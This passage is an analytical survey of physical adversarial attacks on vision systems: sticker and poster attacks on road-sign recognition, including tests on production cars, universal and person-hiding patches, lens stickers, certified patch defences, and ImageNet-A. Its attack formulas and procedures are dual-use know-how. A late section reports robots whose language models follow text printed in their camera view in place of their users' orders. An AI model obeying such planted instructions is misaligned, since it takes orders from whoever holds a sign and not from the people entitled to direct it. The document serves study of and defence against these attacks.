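M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign. To choose the areas, the team first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and penalized the sum of their absolute sizes (p = 1), which favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. The strong changes appeared where the classifier was most vulnerable. The team then put masks over those places and repeated the search with the Euclidean penalty (p = 2). They shaped the masks like graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it.

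NPS is the non-printability score, which penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It comes from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition:

NPS = Σ over sticker colours c of [ Π over printable colours p of |c − p| ].

A product is zero if any factor is zero, so a colour that matches a printable colour adds nothing. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a black sticker would add 0 × 1 = 0 and a mid-grey one would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

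The attacker prints the result, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign. This is again a white-box attack. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, but they did not test the black-box case.

### Lab tests and drive-by tests

The team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN, a small network that distinguishes 17 common American road signs, classified 91% of its test images correctly. The team trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to put stickers on. GTSRB-CNN classified 95.7% of its test images correctly, and 99.4% of the team's own 181 stop-sign photographs.

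For the lab tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and classified a clean sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

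| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Attacker's label | Lab images | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster that covers the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like the graffiti "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

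The main attack used abstract stickers against LISA-CNN. Its 100% success rate was measured at 15 positions around one sign, and the margin was sometimes narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "Stop" 31%. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers failed at some positions, all within ten feet of the sign.

The attackers compared the stickered sign with a clean one. A sign with the same stickers in random places would have been a useful second comparison, because covering part of a sign may cause some errors whatever the pattern. But random covering could hardly explain why the classifier gave the label the attackers had chosen in advance at all 15 positions. The method also works on other objects. When the attackers put one sticker on a microwave oven, a standard image classifier labelled the oven a phone from nine positions out of ten.

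### Why the operating conditions do not exclude graffiti

A photograph of the sign with stickers is a valid input, and almost any operational design domain (ODD) for city driving would include the sign. Eykholt and colleagues show a photograph of a real stop sign with ordinary graffiti next to one of their stickered sign. The two signs look similarly vandalized, and a driver would stop at either.

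Whether the sign is also in-distribution depends on how specifically we describe it. Stop signs with stickers are in-distribution, because a camera car that spends long enough in a city will record some. The exact arrangement of these stickers came from a search, and vandals would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

A developer could add the condition that signs carry no stickers or paint. An inspector can check this without knowing what the model does. But the car must find and examine a sign to detect a violation, which is the task at which the model fails. A car that handed control to the driver at every marked sign would also be of little use in many cities. The developer could instead rely on the road authority to keep signs clean, but an attacker needs only a few minutes between inspections to mark one.

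A narrower condition that permits only harmless stickers would keep the car useful. However, nobody can tell harmless stickers from harmful ones by looking, so the only way to check the condition is to run the model and see whether it is wrong, which amounts to excluding the failures after the fact.

### Whether detectors make the same mistake

An early criticism was that the attack targeted a classifier, while a car needs a detector. The classifier receives a picture that is almost entirely road sign, whereas a detector searches a whole street scene, draws boxes around objects and labels each box. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from an early version of the sticker work. Both detected every altered sign in the published images,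 and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. The team that ran the original tests had cropped each picture closely to the sign and resized it, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while YOLO uses at least 64 by 64 for each prediction and can use the sign's surroundings.

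If a pattern keeps working as the camera's distance and two viewing angles change, the network's errors must form a continuous three-dimensional sheet in the space of images. Lu and colleagues questioned why errors would be so orderly. Training on many views may make a network respond to them alike, so that its mistakes carry over from one view to the next along with its correct answers. Lu and colleagues thought a simpler explanation was that the close cropping had removed most of the variation.

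In the final version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues confirm that they cropped the images by hand, and they report a test with random crops. In that test, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN gave it 60% of the time. Counting any wrong label, the error rates were 90% and 100%, respectively, so close cropping partly explains how often the attacker got the chosen label but explains little of the classifiers' failure.

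The test by Lu and colleagues also had a limitation. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers to fool LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and nobody had yet searched for stickers that would fool YOLO. The test therefore showed only that the attack did not transfer, which is a weaker result than showing that detectors resist attack. Lu and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming detectors were immune, only that there was no evidence of a physical object that could fool one.

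Such evidence arrived within months. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that fooled sign detectors with real stickers or posters. The earliest is by members of Lu's team, and the next extends Robust Physical Perturbations to detectors. Some of these attacks hide a real sign from the detector, while others make it report a sign where there is none. The attacks succeed across many distances, which suggests that a network's errors can have the kind of order that Lu and colleagues had doubted.

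### Forty per cent of the printed signs

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested a production car instead of a downloaded detector, and they could not inspect the car's software. They worked for the automotive security unit of Harman, a supplier of car electronics. They used speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognized no other signs.

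They used their own classifiers to compute altered signs, and restricted the changes to shades of grey so that the alterations could look like wear or sun damage. Few of these signs were likely to fool an unknown system, so the team screened them first. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views. The team picked a smaller set from these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

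The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while the team recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as a success if it froze the system for about a minute, as some did, but as a failure if the system ignored it. The signs had also survived heavy screening, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how likely an arbitrary altered sign is to work. However, an attacker can also screen signs and needs only one that works.

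### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on four borrowed or rented cars of different makes, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one, which they call C2, recognized both, so there were five functions to attack.

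The team reproduced the three hiding attacks that had previously transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of Robust Physical Perturbations and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack against two public detectors, as stand-ins for the unknown software in the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives.

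The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in each of the other two. Those two attacks, Robust Physical Perturbations computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLO, hid the stop sign from C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models.

Three failed runs are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 1 case in 16. But all 84 runs of the 28 combinations failed, which is strong evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to these cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate looks high, because it counts every sale by all five brands, although the team tested only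 one model each from four of them.

### How sign memory changes the odds

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it had left the camera's view. To test this, they parked each car, placed a sign in the camera's view for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in every trial and cleared it only when they passed the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for less than about three seconds.

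Sign memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the system to store it. It also makes it easier to fake one, for the same reason. Suppose a car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = p^m,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

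Over 20 moments, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment works at all of them with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. An attack with only a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

The number of moments, m, depends on the car's speed. If a car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres per second and needs t seconds to store a detection, then m = d/(vt). For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph and started about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph, the same distance takes less than four seconds. With four moments instead of 20, the 90% hiding attack would succeed 66% of the time and the 10% false sign 34% of the time. The slow test therefore favoured the cars, and the same stickers might work better in normal traffic.

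To see how memory affects published results, Wang and colleagues measured how often each hiding attack worked at different distances when the attacker had full access to the detector. They then applied a version of the formula in which p can vary with distance, and averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times.

| Distance from the sign | Robust Physical Perturbations | SIB | FTE |
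|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average over all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with sign memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Robust Physical Perturbations hides the sign 56.8% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. Detecting the sign in that range is enough for a car that remembers signs it has seen, so the average overstates how well the attack works against such a car.

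The figures in the last row are calculated as if the moments were independent, but they aren't. The same stickers are on the sign throughout the approach, usually in the same light, so a system that misses the sign at one moment is more likely to miss it at the next. If the moments were completely dependent, the 90% hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time instead of 12%, and the 10% false sign would appear 10% of the time instead of 88%.

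C2 has sign memory, yet it missed the stop sign throughout the approach in all three runs of each of the two successful attacks. If an attack had a 90% chance of fooling C2 at each of 20 independent moments, the probability of even three successful runs in a row would be about 1 in 550. Either the attacks worked almost perfectly at every moment or the errors at different moments were strongly linked.

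Memory cannot fully explain the other cars' resistance either, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors may matter as much.

### Attacks from late 2025

If memory favours false signs, one would expect attackers to turn to them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertisements, some with pandas in them, but that detectors report as road signs. Such a poster could go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, so the attacker no longer needs to touch a road sign. (This brings the attack close to the printed patches that work in any scene.)

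In outdoor tests on academic detectors, the posters worked in 83.3% of video frames on average. The false stop sign did worst at night, at 47.8%. At that rate, a car with five independent chances to detect the false sign would store it 96% of the time. Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, to try to make them report a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. Between runs, they cleared the sign memory by moving the car away. The false signs appeared on the dashboard or central display in 97% of the runs.

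The correct answer for a false sign is that no sign is there, but 21% of 121 participants thought the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Most of the cars' reports were still errors by human standards, but the posters are less clear-cut cases than a stop sign with a few stickers.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, went back to real signs and aimed for changes that people would overlook. Their patches follow the edge of the sign, take up less than 10% of the image on average, and leave the number or symbol uncovered. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the best success rates across four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. For the physical test, they printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone, cropped the photographs and gave them to the classifiers. Lu and colleagues' 2017 objection applies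 almost unchanged, because the test used neither a detector nor a car.

### When a network's error becomes the system's error

Seshia and colleagues, who study how to specify and verify systems with learned components, give the best reply for carmakers. They argue that a network's error matters only if it makes the whole system violate its requirements, which many errors don't. A car may misread a stop sign in 19 frames and still stop because it reads the sign correctly in the twentieth.

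The tests on cars largely support this reply. Wang and colleagues found that hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average against six academic detectors that the attacker had not used. Their formula for sign memory reduces this to 12.6%, and the rate they measured on the cars was lower still. The success rate per frame therefore greatly overstates the chance that a car would run a stop sign.

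But sign memory protects against missed signs while making the system more likely to accept false ones. Suppose the designers instead make the system accept a sign only after detecting it at 10 or more of the 20 moments. A false sign that appears 10% of the time at each moment would then be accepted about 7 times in a million, compared with 88% of the time with sign memory. A real sign that an attacker hides 90% of the time would be accepted just as rarely, so the hiding attack would almost always succeed. No voting rule can solve both problems when the network detects the false sign and the hidden real sign equally often. The designers have to decide whether a missed stop sign or a needless stop is worse, and on a fast road a needless stop can also cause a collision.

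The reply also depends on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues count a hiding attack as unsuccessful if the car displays the stop sign at any time before passing it. But a car at 30 mph that first recognizes the sign from 10 metres away would have to brake at about 9 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road. Such a late detection is realistic, since stickers often work at a distance and fail close up. The distance of the first detection also matters for false signs. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues found that a car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never for those from older attacks. They attribute the difference to distance. One older pattern worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, while theirs worked from 30.

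A map that lists stop signs could catch one that the camera misses, and so could the driver in a car with driver assistance. The driver is probably the best protection at present, but a fully automated car has no driver. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no mention of any source of information except the camera. Adding sensors helps only if the same attacker cannot fool them too. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on laser scanners, lane recognition and the software that locates the car, as well as on cameras.

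The chance of missing a sign depends on whether errors occur together. Engineers can often treat ordinary faults, such as a flash of glare, as affecting one moment or one sensor at a time, so a system with many chances to detect a sign is very unlikely to miss it. An attacker, however, looks for a pattern that causes the same error at every moment. Evidence from ordinary driving about how rarely errors coincide therefore does not apply to a sign that someone has altered on purpose.

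Secrecy also provided part of the protection in the tests. The 28 failed combinations used attacks that the researchers had computed against other networks. Morgulis and colleagues showed that an attacker can partly make up for lacking access to a car's networks by screening many candidates, and someone who extracted the software from a car would not need to guess. To rely on the reply, a developer would have to attack the complete system with full access to its networks, at normal driving speeds, and record how far away it first recognizes each sign. The outside researchers could not do this because the manufacturers keep the software closed.

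## The printed patch that works in any scene

The attackers who put stickers on a stop sign computed them from photographs of stop signs, and the stickers worked only on those signs. An attacker computes a universal patch once, prints it and puts it anywhere in a camera's view, and the classifier tends to give the label the attacker chose, whatever else the picture shows. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch*.

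### How one pattern comes to work everywhere

The method replaces part of the image outright instead of altering all of it slightly. An operator A(p, x, l, t) takes a patch p, turns and rescales it according to t, and pastes it at location l on a photograph x. The attacker then looks for the patch that

maximizes E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the attacker's label and P is the probability that the network gives it. The average E runs over many photographs, locations, sizes and rotations. At each step, a program pastes the current patch into randomly chosen photographs at random, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts them. The stop-sign attack also averaged over viewing conditions, but here the average includes the scene itself. A pattern that works beside bananas but not beside dogs gets a lower average, so the search moves away from patterns that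 need a particular background.

In the main demonstration, VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the team put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits the way people set up the classification task. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a network has to learn which object is most salient. The patch is more salient to the network than any real object. As a control, the team pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked much less often than the patches.

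Some of the patches look a little like toasters. The team also disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign to make it less noticeable to people, and the disguised patch kept much of its effect.

### Size and transfer

According to the blog post *Adversarial patch* (2018), the patches were very successful at only 10% of the image size when the attacker had full access to the networks. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a square of that area is about 71 pixels wide. Brown and colleagues also tried their printed patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, and it worked to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

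*PatchAttack* (2020) reports a repeat of the attack with patches that covered 8.95% of each image. The attackers computed the patches against one network, VGG19, and then tested them on four others.

| Network | Gave the attacker's label | Still correct when any error would do |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 1.7% | 57.8% |
| ResNeXt50 | 0.1% | 65.3% |
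| MobileNet-V2 | 0.1% | 56.0% |

These patches worked in almost any scene, but on only one network. Brown and colleagues had tried to avoid this limitation by training a single patch against four networks at once, and they tested it on a fifth.

### Why no budget or operating condition excludes the patch

Suppose a patch covers 10% of a 224 by 224 image and changes every colour value under it by half the full range. The largest change is 0.5, about 32 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The Euclidean length of the change is 0.5 × √15,053 ≈ 61, whereas changing every value in the image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.

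Raising the budget until it includes the patch does not help. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every photograph the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell a banana from a dog. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so a patch in one corner that leaves the banana in plain view can have the same norm as a change across the whole image that erases it.

An operational design domain (ODD) is no better at excluding the patch, which is a piece of printed paper in an ordinary scene. Photographs with stickers, posters and printed T-shirts are in-distribution for most cameras, although this exact pattern came from a search. A factory could ban unknown printed objects from a robot's work area and check that people obey the rule, but a city could not do the same for a street. Keeping the road signs clean would not be enough, because the patch can be on a wall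 or a passing van.

### A patch that hides people

Brown and colleagues expected that a toaster patch would make a detector report a toaster without changing its other detections. Later attackers designed patches specifically to evade detectors. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body.

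Their target was YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and makes five predictions for each cell. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object at all) and a score for each class. The attackers minimized

L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj.

L_nps is a non-printability score like the one in the stop-sign attack, L_tv penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. The team ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch at a fixed position in each box the detector drew, with random changes in angle, size, brightness and noise. Because the detector supplies the boxes, attackers need no labelled data and could use footage from the camera they want to fool.

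On test images, the detector still found 26.5% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87.1%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect. The stop-sign tests lacked this kind of control. Patches that lowered the score for "person" instead of the objectness score worked less well, and the detector still found 77.6%. With patches that minimized the product of the two scores, it found 39.3%. One of these patches came to resemble a teddy bear, which is one of the detector's classes.

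These figures come from patches that Thys and colleagues pasted in digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it generally worked well when held in the right position, but they give no count. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

Other patches don't have to overlap the objects they hide. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object in the image, wherever the attacker places the patch. Patches trained on YOLO reduced its mean average precision, a summary score for detectors, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

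Patch size also affects success against detectors. In a small test on eight images, *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) found success rates above 90% for patches that covered 5.78% of the image, but none above 50% for patches narrower than 60 pixels, or about 2% of the image. How well patches transfer between detectors varies widely. In *APRICOT* (2019), patches meant to produce a chosen label succeeded 23–50% of the time on the detector they were made for. On other detectors, their success rate ranged from almost zero to nearly as high. When any false detection counted as a success, the rate exceeded 60% even on other detectors.

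### Dots on the camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, left the scene alone and put a transparent sticker with a few tiny printed dots over the lens. A dot that close to the lens is out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. Li and colleagues modelled its effect on each pixel as

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × γ,

where γ is the dot's colour. The opacity α is highest at the centre of the spot and falls smoothly towards zero.

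Optimizing this formula without constraints would give spots that no printer and lens could produce. The team therefore printed 50 dots, photographed the same scene with and without each one, and fitted the opacity, size and blur to what the camera recorded. That left only the positions and a choice among ten colours to optimize. A program tried every colour at each point of a 45 by 45 grid, one dot at a time, and then used gradients to refine the positions.

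The team filmed five 1,000-frame videos through a lens with six dots on it, each showing a keyboard, a street sign or a coffee mug from various angles and distances. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's label in 52.5% of the frames and the correct one in 26.7%. The attacker's labels included "mouse" for the keyboard and "guitar pick" for the street sign. Ordinary dirt might cause errors, but it probably wouldn't produce the attacker's label in most frames.

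A tighter specification, such as requiring a clean lens, would help here. A technician can check the lens without running the model, and the requirement doesn't make the system less useful. Software could also look for spots that stay in place while the scene changes. The requirement would be harder to meet on a car in winter, whose operational design domain has to allow some dirt.

### Whether real attackers need small changes

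All these attacks are visible, which raises the question of why so much research concerns changes that people cannot see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the usual restriction to small changes has little to do with security. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
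|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds innocent | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
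| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Some attackers would benefit from a change that is harder to notice, for example because they could deny it or use it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a larger one.

Gilmer and colleagues apply this to the stop sign. Making adversarial stickers takes expertise, and the stickers may not transfer to the car's software. Anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that works from every angle. In the terms used here, a knocked-over sign is often not an adversarial example, because a model that reports no stop sign in view may be right. The car still fails to stop, so its designers need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the classifier.

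The argument also applies to attackers who submit unaltered inputs and wait for an error, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The most robust ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboards gets 78.80% of unaltered photographs right, so it misclassifies at least one of five random photographs about 70% of the time. For the best ordinary model, which gets 91.0% right, the figure is about 38%, so the defence has made the system less secure against this attacker.

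Robustness to small changes does not carry over to large ones either. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST digits, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background beyond a thin border around each digit, the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of it.

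Norm budgets remain popular partly because they let researchers reuse each photograph's original label for the altered versions. That is a good reason to use them in research, but it doesn't give developers grounds to expect attackers to stay within them. A robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255 applies only to inputs within that distance of each photograph, which excludes images containing the patch.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of the argument. He thinks an error's predictability matters as well as its frequency, because attackers can exploit errors that are easy to find and repeat. He would therefore choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share q of inputs come from an attacker who stays within 4/255, and the ordinary model gets all of those wrong, the two ImageNet models above do equally well when

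0.910(1 − q) = 0.788(1 − q) + 0.621q, which gives q ≈ 0.16.

The robust model is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs. For two other models compared in the paper, the break-even point is 7.1%. Both calculations depend on knowing which attack to expect. Gilmer and colleagues also accept research on small changes as basic science, as long as researchers don't present it as security work.

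### A defence with a proof

A developer can replace the norm with a limit on the area the attacker controls. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, and can place one square patch with any content anywhere in the image. For example, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image.

1. It prepares 36 masks, each of which blanks out a square of 64 by 64 pixels. The masks start at most 33 pixels apart in each direction, so they overlap enough for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is.
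2. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all 36 answers agree, it outputs that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 new answers agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise, it discards the dissenting answer.
4. If it has discarded every dissenting answer, it outputs the most common answer from step 2.

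To certify a labelled, unaltered image, the developer runs the classifier on it under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. If every answer is correct, no patch of the assumed size can make the defended classifier mislabel that image.

The proof relies on a mask over the whole patch hiding everything the attacker did. At least one answer in step 2 is therefore correct, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. Step 3 rejects any wrong dissenting answer, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the most common answer is wrong, the mask that covers the patch produces a correct dissenting answer. That answer passes step 3 because the patch is already hidden when each second mask is applied, so step 4 never outputs the wrong label.

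On ImageNet, this defence certified 62.1% of the test images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the same classifier without the defence. The 62.1% is a lower bound for any patch attack of that size, unlike accuracy measured against a particular attack, which a stronger attack could reduce.

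The guarantee depends on the assumed patch size, and 2% of the image is small compared with the patches that Brown and colleagues used. The certified share falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, or 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image. The guarantee also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 images, the certified share was 68.2% for a 1% square, 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% for two 1% squares.

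A limit on how much of the image a patch may cover is hard to enforce, because the area depends on the patch's distance from the camera. A 40 cm square placard fills 2% of a square picture at about 2.4 metres if the camera's field of view is 60 degrees wide. If the placard is brought closer, it exceeds a 2% limit and the proof no longer applies.

The defence is also slow. It took about 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres, though several processors could share the work. Because certification requires the correct label, new images can't be certified once the defence is in use. The 62.1% is an estimate of how often the protection will hold, and it doesn't show which images are protected. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify, after deployment, the recovery of the correct label for images that already contain a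 patch.

Masking also depends on how well the classifier handles masked images. On German traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images for two ordinary classifiers, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. After the classifiers were trained on masked signs, these figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The results come from a single training run per version and only digital patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several correct labels.

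### Patches and printed words shown to robots

Some robots now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most earlier patches against these models each worked on only one model. They trained a single patch on features that different models share, and report that it transferred across models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball designed to make a robot's tasks fail when placed in its work area. The attacker needs only the model's outputs to compute the pattern.

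Printed words can have a similar effect. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) explains that CLIP matches images with text, so a word visible in the image competes with the appearance of the objects. SigLIP, the encoder in some newer robot models, has the same weakness. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added misleading speech and on-screen text to videos. On one benchmark, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 9.53% to 43.41%. Further training as a defence lowered the rate for another model only from 60.6% to 52.0%.

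Words can also act as instructions. *CHAI* (2025) presents an attack that optimizes readable signs to redirect robots and vehicles whose models write out a plan before they act. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran 5,670 trials with three general-purpose models as robot planners. Text placed in the robot's view succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning referred to the text.

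The model reads the note correctly but follows it when it should follow its user, which is a different kind of error from mistaking a banana for a toaster. Training a classifier to ignore small changes would not fix that, and people can't judge the right response from the image alone, because it depends on who is entitled to give the robot orders.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three remedies. Warning the model in its instructions stopped 75–100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a second verification step stopped 85–100%. Masking all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. Masking narrows the input specification in a way software can enforce, but a robot that has to read medicine labels or warning signs could not use it.

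## ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched through photographs other people had taken and kept some that a standard classifier got wrong. They left the photographs unaltered, whereas altered pixels, stickers and patches all contain a pattern computed to fool a model. The resulting test set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs of animals and everyday objects from 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes.

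"Natural Adversarial Examples" suggests that ordinary test photographs are too easy. ImageNet's photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and many offer a shortcut. For example, cows often stand in green pastures, so a network can give the right label by recognizing the grass. Adversarial filtration builds a test set from only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong, which removes the photographs for which such shortcuts work.

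### How the team chose the photographs

The team first chose classes that are hard to confuse, so that any error would be serious. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided classes that often appear together, such as "sink" and "medicine cabinet", and classes that are usually backdrops, such as "valley".

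They then downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, a site for wildlife pictures, and used the users' tags as labels. They filtered the photographs using two networks of the widely used ResNet-50 design. One had received further training on just the 200 classes, while the other had learned all thousand, and the team used only its scores for the 200. Both networks classified ten crops of each photograph. A program deleted the photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

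Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others, so the program included each confusion at most 15 times in a shortlist. Graduate students who had memorized the classes then spent several months going through the shortlists by hand. They kept clear, correctly labelled photographs that showed only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for dragonflies:

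| Stage | Photographs | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Left after the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Selected by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The 11% is not an error rate for dragonfly photographs. An ordinary test gives a classifier one attempt at each photograph, but this filter gave two networks ten crops each and deleted the photograph if any attempt succeeded, which makes 11% too low. Some of the 8,925 photographs may show only a distant speck or carry the wrong label, so that the networks' answers to them were not clear errors, which would make 11% too high. iNaturalist's users also decide what to photograph and upload, so the download was not a random sample of what any particular system would receive.

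The 0.1% figure is no better an estimate, because it depends on how long the students spent selecting images. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more dragonfly photographs with more time.

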